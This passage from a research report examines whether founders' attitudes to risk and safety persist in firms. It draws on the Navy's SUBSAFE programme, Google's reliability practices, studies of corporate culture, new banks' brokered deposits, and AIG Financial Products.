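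By 2024 the exceptions had grown. Writing for USENIX, an association for computing professionals, Treynor Sloss and his colleague Tim Falzone explained that Google's products now had losses that "must never occur", such as privacy breaches and lost data, and so had error budgets of zero. They described a 2021 outage that the old methods had failed to prevent. A program that trims the computing resources of Google's internal services received wrong figures and scheduled a cut that would leave a critical service with far less than it needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody was notified, and the cut caused a major outage. Google's reliability engineers now also use a method from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that looks for dangerous conditions before any loss has happened. Treynor Sloss thus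 helped to revise the team's original practices 21 years after he founded it, as Google's products changed.

### Defence

A weapon may have to work the first time it is used in combat, so defence organizations try to find mistakes during design and testing. Peter Dahl, a former defence contractor, told Google that a new system commonly took a year to design and then three weeks to program. Officials write a specification, inspectors certify that the product meets it, and someone in the chain of command signs for the decision. Jeff Stevenson, a former nuclear submarine engineer, remembered that opening a valve took an operator, a supervisor and a third person on the telephone to the officer in charge of the engines. Crews and taxpayers bear the losses from a failure, and classification limits what they can find out.

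The American submarine force learned part of its discipline from the loss of the USS *Thresher*, the first of a new class of nuclear submarine, which sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963 with 129 people on board. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best guess at the cause. The *Thresher* had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, a shipyard tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship, and found 14 percent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 of the joints could have been bad. The Navy believes that at least one gave way and flooded the engine room, that the water shorted out electrical equipment and shut down the reactor, and that ice blocked the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks.

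Less than two months later the Navy began SUBSAFE. The programme covers only what keeps water out and lets a flooded submarine get back to the surface. Its central rule is that a part counts as safe only with written proof, such as a test result or a signed record of a weld, however good the worker who made it. The Navy keeps these records for the life of the submarine, and they can trace metal back to the quarry it came from, according to *USS Thresher* (2023), an article from NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships. One office sets the technical standards, another manages cost and schedule, and a third inspects the work, each independent of the others. The Navy had put the schedule ahead of tests on the *Thresher*, and this separation makes that harder to do again.

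According to Sullivan, the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. It has since lost only the *Scorpion*, in 1968, which the SUBSAFE programme had not certified. Sullivan thought the evidence showed that SUBSAFE would not have saved it. Submarines improved in other ways after 1963, so SUBSAFE probably does not account for all of this very large drop in losses.

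The good habits had to be maintained. In the mid-1980s, reviews found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy had recently set up an independent office to audit the work. Each year, the Navy now makes staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

The Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons from the early 1950s until 1989. Plutonium escaped in fires in 1957 and 1969 and from leaking drums of waste oil. The public learned how far it had spread largely because Edward Martell, a chemist who did not work there, tested soil outside the plant after the second fire and found plutonium in it. The government agency that owned the plant then acknowledged that the drums had leaked. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant in 1989, and Rockwell International, the contractor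 that had run it, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992.

Both organizations kept secrets, but the Navy was much more careful, probably because of who could check the work and who was in danger. The Navy's auditors had access to classified work and did not answer to the managers responsible for the schedule. Submarine designers and senior managers also routinely go on sea trials. At Rocky Flats, the agency in charge of safety also needed the plant's output, and the people living downwind could not inspect the plant or read its records.

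### What the four profiles predict

If founders bring their habits with them, battery firms started by people from each of these settings should differ in roughly the following ways when a routine test finds a cell that overheats.

- Former traders should stop quickly if the fault is costing them money, and be slower if it mostly threatens other people or is very unlikely. They should keep their methods secret.
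- Former academics should publish the chemistry and leave safety to whoever runs each laboratory. Junior staff should face more of the danger, and outsiders should hear less about accidents than about discoveries.
- Former consumer technology staff should ship early, watch the cells closely and investigate faults frankly. Their worst errors should involve harm that a software update can't fix.
- Former defence staff should ship late, with thorough records, and say little in public.

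These are guesses about averages, and each setting has exceptions. Trading employs both the person who wants a bigger bet and the person who switches off the machine. *Navigating Institutional Complexity* (Palermo, Power and Ashby, 2017) describes the same tension in British banks and insurers after the financial crisis, where staff struggled to balance a logic of opportunity, which values taking risks, with a logic of precaution, which values control. At Texas Tech, researchers needed advance approval for work with human subjects, laboratory animals or recombinant DNA, but not for making explosives, so a founder who had worked with animals there would have learned to ask permission first, while one who had made explosives would not. Google applied one standard to slow pages and another to leaked contacts. The Navy that lost the submarine *Thresher* created the SUBSAFE safety program a few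 months later.

The industry a founder came from, such as defence or academia, predicts little by itself about how a new firm will handle danger. The founder's actual job is probably a better guide, especially whether the founder had the power to stop work and whether a failure would have hurt the founder or someone they knew. Few company histories record that much about a founder's earlier work, and researchers who know only the industry should expect weak results.

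## Statistical studies of how long company culture lasts and whether it travels

The Carl Zeiss case doesn't show how often founding habits last. To find out, researchers score the cultures of hundreds or thousands of firms and measure how much the scores change over the years. Some also compare new firms with their founders' former employers. Most of these researchers wanted to explain culture, staffing or products, so their results bear on safety only indirectly.

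### Firm fixed effects

Much of this work relies on the firm fixed effect, the part of a firm's score that stays constant throughout a study. Suppose an inspector visits the traders' and the professors' battery firms every year and scores each out of 20 for how readily its staff report faults.

| Year | Traders' firm | Professors' firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | 17 |
| 3 | 9 | 16 |
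| 4 | 9 | 16 |
| Average | 9 | 16 |

The eight scores average 12.5, so the firm fixed effect is −3.5 for the traders' firm and +3.5 for the professors' firm. Both firms scored a point below their own average in the first year and a point above it in the second. A change that affects every firm in the same year, such as a new inspector who marks more generously, is a year effect.

The squared distances of the scores from 12.5 add up to 102. If each firm had scored exactly its own average every year, the total would have been 98. The firm effects therefore explain 98/102, or about 96 percent, of the variation, and the year effects explain the other 4 percent.

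So the gap between the two firms was very steady. The calculation cannot identify the cause, because a firm fixed effect combines everything about a firm that did not change during the four years. The professors' firm might have scored higher because of its founders, a strict local fire department, or a fire that frightened everyone the year before the inspector's first visit.

If each firm had the same chief executive for all four years, researchers could not separate the executive's influence from the firm's. Suppose instead that the traders' firm replaced its chief executive after the second year and its average was 9 both before and after. That would suggest that the leader made little difference. Executives who have run two or more firms are especially useful, because researchers can check whether the score moves with the person.

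### Twenty years of earnings calls

The 2026 version of *Set in Stone*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, applies this method to 6,917 firms on American stock exchanges from 2002 to 2021. It relies on earnings calls, in which executives discuss their company's results and answer investors' questions. In an earlier project, Li and others used machine learning to build a dictionary of words associated with five values: innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork. A firm's culture score for a year measures how much its executives used these words when answering questions.

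Each year the researchers sorted firms into four equal groups by score and followed the groups for a decade. At the start, the top group scored 14.2 points more than the bottom group, a large gap given that the average firm scored 14.9. Ten years later the gap was 8.1 points, with most of the narrowing in the first few years. Some of the narrowing was probably noise, since a firm that reached the top group through one unusual year would soon fall back.

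Li and colleagues then separated the effects of firms, chief executives and years for 2,587 larger firms. Their statistical model explained about three quarters of the variation in culture scores. Of that explained variation, firm fixed effects accounted for 86 percent, chief executives for 13 percent, and the year for 1 percent. The firm share was lower for sales (63 percent) and capital spending (54 percent) but slightly higher for debt (89 percent), so steady differences between firms are not unique to culture.

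These figures do not clearly separate the effects of firms from those of chief executives. Firm effects alone explained 61 percent of the variation in culture scores, and chief executive effects alone explained 60 percent. The two overlap because most of the executives led only one firm and many of the firms had only one chief executive during the study. To separate them, the researchers examined 122 firms that had employed at least one of 117 executives who had run two or more firms. In this group, firm effects accounted for 95 percent of the explained variation and chief executives for 1 percent, so culture scores mostly did not follow executives from one firm to another.

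Li and colleagues think the steady part of the score dates largely from a firm's early years. Because their data begin in 2002, they could not observe those years for most firms, so they used the score from the year a firm first listed on a stock exchange. Among 1,236 firms that listed in 2002 or later, those that scored one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) higher at listing tended to score 0.452 standard deviations higher afterwards, after accounting for industry, size, age, profitability and several other features. The next strongest predictor was the ratio of a firm's market value to its book value, at 0.167.

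To check whether the score lasted only because the founder was still in charge, the researchers dropped every year in which they knew a founder was chief executive or sat on the board. The link between a firm's score at listing and its later scores remained, but it weakened over time. They estimated that one extra point at listing went with about 0.38 of a point five years later and 0.30 of a point after fifteen years. The test removed just a tenth of the observations. The researchers had collected founders' names only for firms that had at some time been in the S&P 1500, an index of larger American companies, so they probably missed founders who still ran smaller firms.

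### What the culture scores leave out

None of the five values is safety. Integrity and quality come closest, but executives can talk about quality on every call while their engineers skip tests. The scores also depend on what executives choose to tell investors, so Li and colleagues repeated the work with more than 4 million anonymous employee reviews from the website Glassdoor. Firm effects were even larger, at 93 percent, which makes it unlikely that the steadiness comes only from how executives handle calls. But the reviews were scored on the same five values, so they don't measure safety either.

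Another problem is that the measurements start years after the founding. Half of the firms with known founding dates were more than nine years old when they listed, and the average age was almost 18. By then a firm may have been through several chief executives, a merger or a serious accident. The result held, with a somewhat smaller effect, for 427 firms that listed within ten years of their founding. Li and colleagues also found little change in Glassdoor scores around the time of listing, and similar persistence in private firms. These checks show that culture is usually steady by the time anyone measures it, but they don't remove the gap between founding and measurement.

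A difference between organizations that stays constant for twenty years could have begun at any time before then. The US Navy's submarine force started its SUBSAFE safety program after the loss of the *Thresher* in 1963, decades after the force was founded. Scores for the force's care over submarine hulls from 2002 to 2021 would probably have been high and steady, and a researcher who didn't know about the *Thresher* might have credited the force's founders.

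Li and colleagues found links between founders and their firms' first available scores. Scores were higher when the founder's surname suggested ancestry in a country whose people tend to dislike uncertainty, and when the founder was born in a racially diverse county. They were lower when the founder reached the usual age for a first job during a recession. The researchers argue that these links are probably causal, because a firm doesn't choose its founder. But investors choose which founders to back, and most of these firms had listed well before 2002, so their first score could come decades after the founding. Founder traits and firm characteristics together explained only about 14 percent of the variation in those scores. The traits did not include the industry or profession the founder came from.

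### Chief executives and staff who do not fit

Schein thought that a culture lasts partly because people who don't share it leave. Li and colleagues tested this on chief executives who took over when their predecessors died, fell ill or retired. They again used surnames to estimate how comfortable each executive was with uncertainty, and assumed that the predecessor had suited the firm. The further successors were from their predecessors on this measure, the more likely they were to leave within three years. Each step from one quarter of the ranking to the next added about 2 percentage points to the chance of leaving.

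They found a similar pattern among 1.8 million immigrant employees at 3,538 firms. They estimated each person's values from average survey answers in the country where the person had gone to university. Employees whose estimated values were closer to their firm's were less likely to leave. National averages and surnames are both poor guides to one person's values, so both results are only suggestive. If the same thing happens with attitudes to danger, a careless firm could become more careless as the people who keep asking for tests leave.

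Scores rose after a change of chief executive but returned to their old level within a few years. Even when the previous chief executive had left because of poor performance, the rise reversed in the third year. Li and colleagues acknowledge exceptions such as Microsoft, which became more innovative under Satya Nadella, but also mention Uber, where a new chief executive found the culture slow to change.

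They also found that culture scores did not change significantly in the three years after 190 accounting frauds or 217 bankruptcies, though the bankrupt firms' scores fell noticeably. This is weak evidence against the idea that a crisis re-imprints a firm, because staff may learn very different lessons from a fraud than from a fire, and a firm could change how it checks its accounts without changing how its executives talk about teamwork.

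### The Stanford Project on Emerging Companies

James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied firms closer to their founding. In 1994 they began the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed young technology firms in Silicon Valley. They identified 676 firms that were no more than ten years old and had at least ten employees, approached 250 of them, and persuaded 100 to take part (Baron, Burton and Hannan, *The Road Taken*, 1996). The project eventually covered 177 independent firms.

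Interviewers asked each founder whether they had started the firm with an organizational model in mind, and asked the current chief executive about the model now. About two thirds of the first hundred founders could describe one. One founder, who admired Hewlett-Packard, wanted staff to feel like family and remembered Bill Hewlett cooking hamburgers at the company picnic. Another summed up the firm's model as "you work, you get paid."

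Founders gave different answers about what would keep people at the firm, whom to hire, and how to control the work. Most of the clear answers fell into five combinations. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) counted how many founders had started with each combination, and how many of those firms had a chief executive who described the same one when researchers contacted the firm.

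| Model | What keeps staff | Whom to hire | What controls the work | Founders | Same model later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | People with the skills needed now | Colleagues and shared culture | 49 | 25 |
| Star | Challenging work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 | 6 |
| Commitment | Emotional attachment | People who fit in | Colleagues and shared culture | 11 | 7 |
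| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | People with the skills needed now | Formal procedures | 8 | 5 |
| Autocracy | Money | People with the skills needed now | The boss's direct oversight | 5 | 3 |
| Other | Varied | Varied | Varied | 70 | 48 |

Founding models were much less durable than the culture scores in *Set in Stone*. Of the 86 firms that began with one of the five models, only 46 still had it, although the typical firm was about six years old. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) found that 64 percent of firms with a founder as chief executive had kept the founding model on all three points, compared with 24 percent of other firms. This supports the view that conduct depends on present leaders. But the researchers treated the chief executive's description as the firm's model, so a new chief executive with different ideas would count as a change of model even if the staff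 carried on as before. In some founder-led firms, the same person may have described both the original and the current model.

An earlier result from the project, which Hannan and colleagues cite, suggests that founders' ideas could outlast their time in charge. The founder's original model predicted well how heavily the firm was later staffed with managers and administrators, while the current chief executive's model did not predict this at all. The researchers also took this as a sign that founders had not simply adjusted their memories to match how the firm had turned out.

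### What happened to firms that changed

Hannan and colleagues followed the firms until June 2001, through the technology boom and crash. Of the 154 firms in this part of the study, 28 failed, which means they closed, disappeared, or sold themselves in circumstances that observers saw as a failure. At any given time, firms that had changed their founding model were about three times as likely to fail as firms that had kept it. Hiring an outsider as chief executive while keeping the model made no clear difference. Changing the model did not clearly affect a firm's chance of listing on a stock exchange. Among the 42 firms that did list, however, the market value of those that had changed without hiring an outsider grew about 5 percent a month more slowly. Over three years, that would leave a firm worth less than a fifth as much as an otherwise identical one.

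Baron and colleagues also found that employee turnover rose with the number of points on which a firm's model had changed. Firms that had changed had fewer staff with at least five years' service and more who had joined in the past six months. The researchers cautiously concluded that the long-serving employees were the ones leaving. That could be harmful in dangerous work, where long-serving staff may be the only people who remember a near miss, as at Texas Tech.

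Changing the model may not have caused the failures, because a firm that is running out of money may both change its model and fail. Hannan told Rigoglioso (2007), who summarized the work for Stanford, that firms often changed how they managed staff in order to cut costs. The researchers measured the changes before the failures and controlled for revenue, industry and funding, but they could not date each change or rule out every other cause. With only 28 failures, the estimate is also imprecise.

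If changing the founding model does increase the risk of failure, firms that abandon their founders' ways would be less likely to survive long enough to list, so the listed firms in the earnings-call study would show more continuity than young firms do. Li and colleagues found the same continuity in firms that had later left the stock exchange, but those firms too had survived long enough to list. The Stanford project also misses the earliest failures, because it included only firms that had reached ten employees.

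Baron and colleagues noted that the star model, which gives talented people a great deal of autonomy, resembles the way academic science works. Among the medical technology and research firms in the project, 42 percent began with this model or a close variant, against fewer than 2 percent of the other firms. Many of the founders and scientists in the medical technology and research firms came from universities and may have brought the model with them, but it may also suit research regardless of who does it.

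### Do habits travel with founders?

In *Cultural Spawning*, Ahn and Greve (2025) tested whether founders carry the culture of their former employer, the parent organization, into their start-ups. They took American technology start-ups from Crunchbase, a database of young companies, and used software to identify cultural elements in Glassdoor reviews of the start-ups and their parents. Founders did carry over parts of the parent's culture. The resemblance was stronger when the founder had worked at the parent longer, when the parent's culture was internally consistent, and when it was unusual.

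These conditions are more useful for prediction than an industry label. They suggest that someone who spent twenty years in the submarine force would bring more of its habits to a battery firm than someone who spent two years at a typical bank. But Ahn and Greve studied technology companies, where a founder's old and new workplaces are often much more alike than a submarine and a battery firm.

Co-founders may also dilute one another's habits. In *Agreeing to Be Different*, Ahn proposes that founders from very different employers, especially those with similar power, settle their disagreements by adopting the culture that people already take for granted. A battery firm started by a trader and a professor might therefore end up with a culture like that of any other technology firm.

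In *Falling Not Far from the Tree*, Feldman, Ozcan and Reichstein studied working practices instead of culture. They used a survey and official registers to compare start-ups with their parents and with other established organizations. Start-ups' practices overlapped almost 10 percent more with their parents' than with those of other established firms. About 70 percent of the comparisons with other organizations showed less similarity than the average start-up had with its parent. If parentage made no difference, the share would probably be nearer half. So start-ups do inherit practices from their parents, but they also share most of those practices with firms their founders never worked for.

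Founders were also selective. They were more likely to bring practices that were clearly defined, had an obvious effect, and suited a new firm. In safety, a checklist fits this description. An independent inspection office like the submarine force's probably does not, because a firm with ten employees can't spare the people. Its effect is also hard to show, since its successes are accidents that never happen. A former submariner might therefore bring the paperwork but not the office that enforces it.

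In *Set in Stone*, Li and colleagues followed chief executives who had worked at one firm for at least three years before running another. If the old firm had a high culture score, the new firm's rating for product safety and quality tended to improve after the executive arrived. The ratings came from MSCI, which assesses firms for investors. The effect was small, and the statistical evidence was modest. But the result suggests that leaders can bring better practices with them even though they barely change the new firm's culture score. That would make sense if an executive can change what a firm does without changing how its people talk.

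### Digital cameras, 1991 to 2006

The most relevant evidence on industry origin comes from a consumer product, the digital camera. In *The influence of prior industry affiliation on framing in nascent industries*, Benner and Tripsas (2012) studied the market from 1991 to 2006, when companies from photography, computers and consumer electronics were all entering it. According to strategy+business' *The Shaping of New Product Features*, which describes an earlier draft, they tracked the features of all 682 mass-market models that 83 firms launched in the United States.

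Each group of firms designed its first digital cameras around what it already knew. Photography companies thought of the digital camera as a version of the film camera, and were the first to offer high resolution, optical zoom and removable storage. Consumer electronics firms, which already made camcorders, led in offering screens. Half of the photography firms did not offer short movies until 2001, two years after the electronics firms. Computer makers treated the camera as a PC accessory. They introduced editing software and webcam functions but were slow to improve resolution and zoom.

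Benner and Tripsas found that firms also imitated others, at first mostly those from the same prior industry. This complicates the theory of isomorphism, because this early imitation kept firms from different industries distinct. As firms gained experience with a feature, their prior industry had less influence on their choices. This change was slow, since the photography firms still lagged on the movie feature ten years after the first digital cameras appeared.

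### Why culture can last while product habits fade

The two findings are compatible partly because they concern different things. Suppose four camera makers keep exactly the same culture scores for twenty years. The two that came from photography score 20 and 8, and the two that came from electronics score 19 and 9. Firm fixed effects explain all of the variation, because no firm's score ever changes. Prior industry explains none of it, because each pair averages 14. A firm's score in one year would perfectly predict its score in the next, but knowing its prior industry would not help.

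The speed of feedback may also affect how long habits last. A camera maker that leaves out a popular feature loses sales within a year or two, and it can copy the feature from a rival's camera. Rare dangers give no such quick feedback, and a firm can't see how its rivals handle warnings. Habits that quickly affect sales should therefore fade sooner than habits that matter only in a rare emergency.

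A stable environment probably helps a culture last, too. Li and colleagues cite a study of national cultures by Giuliano and Nunn, who found that traditions lasted longer where the climate had varied little between generations. By the same reasoning, founding habits should last longer in a settled industry than in one whose technology and rules keep changing. Digital cameras changed greatly in those fifteen years, while many of the firms in the earnings-call study were decades old.

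If this is right, a firm's prior industry should show up most in how its staff respond to rare warnings and least in the design of its products. To test this, researchers would need to compare near misses at firms that came from different industries but had all been making the same product for years. Firms seldom publish their near misses, and those that do may be more careful than the rest.

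## Founders and risk-taking in banks and insurers

Organizations seldom disclose near misses, but American banks regularly publish what they own and how they fund it. Thousands of them do much the same work under similar rules, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures their customers' deposits, lists the banks that fail. Researchers can therefore study how a bank's founders relate to its measurable risks. These risks are financial, so they are better evidence of risk appetite than of safety culture.

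### New banks and brokered deposits

A bank normally lends out local customers' deposits, which a new bank needs time to attract. It can grow faster by taking brokered deposits, which come from outside brokerage firms. One bank founder called them "a quick and easy way to fund growth". Others called them "hot money", because in a downturn they are more likely to disappear or become much more expensive, while the bank's loans may have years left to run. Regulators treat heavy use of them as a warning sign.

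*Founding Teams as Carriers of Competing Logics* (Almandoz, 2014) used brokered deposits to measure risk-taking at 225 of the 420 local banks that opened in the United States between June 2006 and September 2009. It also drew on more than 2,100 documents and interviews with 73 founders. According to IESE Insight's *Risk-taking by banks*, a summary from Almandoz's business school, founders with financial careers, such as investment bankers, accountants and insurance providers, represented a financial logic, in which a bank is an investment. Members of many voluntary associations, such as the Red Cross, the Boy Scouts or a country club, represented a community logic, in which a bank is a service to the town.

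Banks with more financiers among their founders used more brokered deposits, while banks whose founders had more community ties used fewer. The financiers wanted to reach a size at which they could sell the bank profitably, without waiting for local deposits to build up. The founders with community ties cared more about running a bank that would last. These differences persisted, at least in banks this young, even though regulators and consultants were pressing all of them to operate in similar ways.

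The effect was strong in founding teams of 12 and much weaker in teams of seven. Almandoz suggested that people in a large group feel less responsible for its decisions and tend to act as they think someone of their background should, while members of a small group rely more on their own judgement. The difference may also arise because the measure is less reliable for small teams, since misjudging one founder would change the share of financiers by 14 percentage points in a team of seven but only 8 points in a team of 12.

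The study can't show whether a financial career makes people take more risk or whether people who like risk choose financial careers. The difference between large and small teams is weak evidence against the second explanation, because a personal taste for risk should show up at least as clearly in a small team, where each founder has more say. A regulator can decide which banks to watch without knowing which explanation is right. The answer does matter to a bank's board, because training might change a habit learned at work but would probably do less to change a lifelong taste.

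Founders' connections may matter as much as their attitudes. *Arriving at the Starting Line* (Almandoz, 2012) found that teams with strong community ties attracted more local support and were more likely to succeed in opening their banks. Such teams may also find it easier to attract local deposits and so need brokers less, which could explain some of what looks like caution.

Almandoz's study also can't show that the founders' influence lasts. The oldest of the banks was about eight years old when the study came out, and some founders were probably still in charge. The evidence for a similar effect in larger and older banks is weaker. *Cultures of Risk* (2016), a conference abstract, describes a test of two other logics at major commercial banks from 1998 to 2014, the idea that a bank should maximize shareholder value and the idea that it depends on its traders' cleverness. In preliminary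 results, neither had a robust effect on how much market risk the banks took. The test covered ideas that spread as commercial banks moved into investment banking, not the founders' ideas, so it does not directly contradict Almandoz.

### Whether banks learned from the 1998 crisis

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its debt. Investors around the world sold risky assets, the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed, and Citigroup and Chase Manhattan each lost about half their stock-market value in two months. If a crisis can lastingly change a bank's approach to risk, this one should have. *This Time Is the Same* (Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz, 2011) tests this by comparing how 347 American financial firms, nearly all banks, fared in 1998 and in the crisis that began in 2007.

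They tested two hypotheses. Under the learning hypothesis, a bank that suffers badly in one crisis changes its risk culture, business model or risk appetite, and does better in the next. Under the business model hypothesis, the bank's way of making money leaves it exposed, and it suffers again because it doesn't change, whether because changing would be unprofitable or for some other reason. If neither hypothesis held, a bank's losses in one crisis would not predict its losses in the other.

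Some bankers thought they had learned from 1998. Lehman Brothers' chief executive, who had also run the bank then, said in March 2008, "We learned a ton in '98," but Lehman went bankrupt six months later. In 2004, a Goldman Sachs executive who remembered 1998 got permission for the bank to borrow for longer periods, so that it would depend less on lenders who could quickly withdraw their money.

Results across the whole group fit the business model hypothesis much better. The average bank lost 26 percent of its stock-market value in 1998. For every additional 10 percentage points a bank lost that year, it lost on average about 6.6 points more per year between July 2007 and December 2008. By the end of 2009, 26 of the 347 firms (7.5 percent) had failed. After allowing for features such as size and debt, a bank whose 1998 result was one standard deviation (12.5 points) worse was 5 percentage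 points more likely to fail.

Only the fifth of banks that had done worst in 1998 did clearly worse than the rest in the later crisis, so the study is evidence of lasting fragility but not of lasting prudence. The link between performance in the two crises also appeared only in the larger half of the banks, those with more than about $2 billion in assets. Almandoz's local banks were new and mostly much smaller, so the two studies together don't show that founders' attitudes led to losses decades later.

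Mergers did not explain the link. Many banks had merged between the crises, but Fahlenbrach and colleagues got similar results when they kept only the 288 banks whose names had not changed. Individual leaders did not explain it either. About 43 percent of the banks had the same chief executive in 1998 and 2006, and the researchers found no clear difference between those banks and the others. This is evidence against the view that conduct depends mainly on whoever is in charge.

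They then looked at the 51 banks that were in the worst third in both crises. The table shows how these banks funded themselves just before each crisis, as average shares of their liabilities.

| Source of funds | 51 worst banks, 1997 | Other banks, 1997 | 51 worst banks, 2006 | Other banks, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt due within a year | 27% | 9% | 18% | 8.5% |
| Customer deposits | 59% | 84% | 65% | 79% |

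The 51 banks also had about 30 percent higher leverage, meaning more assets for each dollar of shareholders' money. Their assets had grown 45 percent faster than other banks' in the three years before the 1998 crisis and 70 percent faster in the three years before the later one. Like the banks with many financiers among their founders, they had funded rapid growth with money that could be withdrawn quickly.

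The study by Fahlenbrach and colleagues can't separate culture from business model. A bank might borrow short and grow fast because its staff enjoy risk, or because cautious people worked out that doing so is profitable in its market. The researchers point out that shareholders may even have gained on average from accepting a higher chance of failure. Both explanations predict that the same banks will do badly in both crises. Allowing for recent growth weakened the link between banks' performance in the two crises by about a quarter, and allowing for short-term funding left it unchanged. The remaining link could come from culture or from some unmeasured part of the business. Separating them would take a direct measure of each bank's culture from before 1998, but the earnings-call scores that Li and colleagues use begin in 2002.

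Fahlenbrach and colleagues also could not rule out that some banks tried to learn from 1998 by moving money into assets widely thought to be safer, such as highly rated mortgage securities, which then did unexpectedly badly in 2007.

### How leaders pass on a founder's attitude to risk

If replacing the chief executive changes so little, boards may be choosing successors who think like their predecessors. Pan, Siegel and Wang (2017), in *Corporate Risk Culture*, found evidence of this in companies generally. Leaders of the same firm tended to share an attitude to risk that went back to the founders, mainly because firms selected leaders with similar preferences. Differences between founders helped to explain lasting differences between firms, such as their spending on research and development. When a firm's shared attitude changed, its investment changed too. Li and colleagues suggest that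 a firm's culture may also influence its chief executive after the appointment.

Pan, Siegel and Wang inferred leaders' attitudes from their names and from scores for the countries their families came from, much as Li and colleagues did. Their later study of chief executives, *The Cultural Origin of CEOs' Attitudes toward Uncertainty* (2020), used 8,250 surnames, most commonly British, German, Irish and Italian, according to Discovery at Carlson's *The impact of a CEO's cultural heritage*. The study found that chief executives whose ancestors came from more uncertainty-averse countries were less likely to buy other companies, and preferred familiar industries when they did.

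A surname usually follows only the father's line, and the family may have emigrated generations ago. The country scores describe the people who stayed, and those who left were probably less troubled by uncertainty than their neighbours. Errors like these are more likely to hide a real link than to create a false one. A more serious problem is that families from the same country often settled in the same places and entered the same trades, so a surname may partly reflect a region or an industry. Ancestry also would not distinguish the two battery firms, because a trader and a professor with the same surname would get the same score.

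### State branching laws and later takeovers

A bank's origins include the laws it was founded under as well as its founders. Before 1978, American banks could do business only in their home states. Some states let them open branches anywhere in the state, some limited each bank to a single office, and others allowed something in between. Deregulation then let banks buy banks in other states. Marquis and Huang (2010), in *Acquisitions as exaptation*, studied how banks from these states behaved afterwards.

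Marquis and Huang followed about 25,000 banks from 1978 to 2001. Banks founded in states that allowed statewide branching were more than 43 percent more likely to buy other banks, according to HKUST (2011), a summary from Huang's university. Bank of America, for example, began in San Francisco and soon opened branches in Los Angeles. To run them from a distance, it built a network of auditors, regular reports and common procedures for handling cheques and collecting debts. Marquis and Huang argued that such skills later helped banks manage the firms they bought. They called this "exaptation", a term from biology for a feature suited to one purpose coming to serve another. The effect was weaker for banks founded where roads were poor, towns were few, or farmers' movements had campaigned against big banks.

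Skill may not be the whole explanation. *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, an earlier conference paper by Marquis, reported that banks founded in states with greater economic resources also bought more banks, even after allowing for present conditions. Marquis and Huang's study suggests that an imprint can go unnoticed for decades, which would make it harder to use origins for forecasts. Someone who checked in 1975 whether founding laws predicted purchases across state lines would have found nothing, because banks were not allowed to make any. Being good at absorbing other banks makes it easier to grow fast, and fast growth was common among the banks that did badly in both crises. But Marquis and Huang studied purchases, not losses, so whether the skill made banks more fragile is a guess.

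### AIG Financial Products, 1987 to 2008

Former traders founded AIG Financial Products, a unit of American International Group (AIG), which was once the world's largest insurance company. Twenty-one years later, the unit's losses led to what was then the most expensive rescue of a private company in American history. The unit's early history does not fit well with the idea that its trading origin led to recklessness, although the losses seem to support it.

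Howard Sosin, Randy Rackson and Barry Goldman worked at Drexel Burnham Lambert, a firm known for junk bonds (risky corporate debt). They wanted to sell interest-rate swaps, contracts that protect a customer against changes in borrowing costs, that would last for decades. Few customers would accept such a long promise from a firm with Drexel's credit rating. *Innovators led AIG unit's striking rise* (O'Harrow and Dennis, 2008) describes how Sosin took the idea to Maurice "Hank" Greenberg, who ran AIG and was proud of its top AAA credit rating. They signed an agreement in January 1987. The three founders brought ten Drexel colleagues and kept 38 percent of the profit. The new AIG unit took its profit from a deal at the start, even if the deal would run for 30 years, and AIG would have to pay if it later went wrong.

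The traders appear to have been strict about risk, even though these terms gave them a reason to be careless. They built a computer system that tracked the changing value of every part of every trade. They also hedged their deals by making other trades that would gain if the first ones lost. Their profit came from the difference between what the customer paid and what the hedges cost. On a $1 billion swap with the Italian government in July 1987, that difference was more than $3 million. Sosin was wary of deals that depended on a borrower repaying, because the system could not control that risk, and told staff, "We want to be the first rat to leave the sinking ship." When a deal of this kind went bad in 1992, the unit sold out as fast as it could and still lost $100 million.

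Much of this account comes from the founders, who had reason to remember themselves as careful. But Greenberg fell out with them badly, and the *Fact Sheet on AIGFP*, which gives his side, also describes hedging as the policy from the beginning.

By 1993 Greenberg distrusted Sosin enough to set up a secret group that built a parallel system to track the unit's trades. Sosin and Rackson left that August. Their successor, Tom Savage, kept the founders' rules on hedging and agreed to defer half of staff pay for several years. Greenberg warned Savage's staff that if they ever damaged the AAA rating, "I'm coming after you with a pitchfork." A year after the founders left, the unit had the same hedging rules and arguably better incentives. But competitors were copying its products and profit margins were shrinking, and Savage urged the staff to find more complicated deals in new areas.

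In 1998 the unit began selling credit default swaps on bundles of loans, according to *AIG Remains in TARP as TARP's Largest Investment* (2012) by SIGTARP, the inspector general for the US government's bailout programme. The buyer of a swap pays a regular fee, and the seller covers the loss if the debt defaults. Many of the swaps covered the supposedly safest parts of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which repackaged risky slices of mortgage debt. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, explains that the law did not treat these swaps as insurance, so AIG did not have to set aside money for losses. The unit set aside none, because its staff were almost certain that it would never have to pay.

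The unit also promised to hand over collateral, in cash or top-rated securities, if the debt it had insured fell in price or if AIG lost its rating. Specialist bond insurers were not allowed to pay until a real loss occurred. The unit had stopped hedging as a trader would and had never built up reserves as an insurer would, but it still had a trader's obligation to post collateral when prices moved against it. Its dependence on AIG's credit rating lasted better than anything else from its founding. The founders had used the rating to sell long-term contracts that they then hedged, but their successors used it to sell protection backed only by AIG itself.

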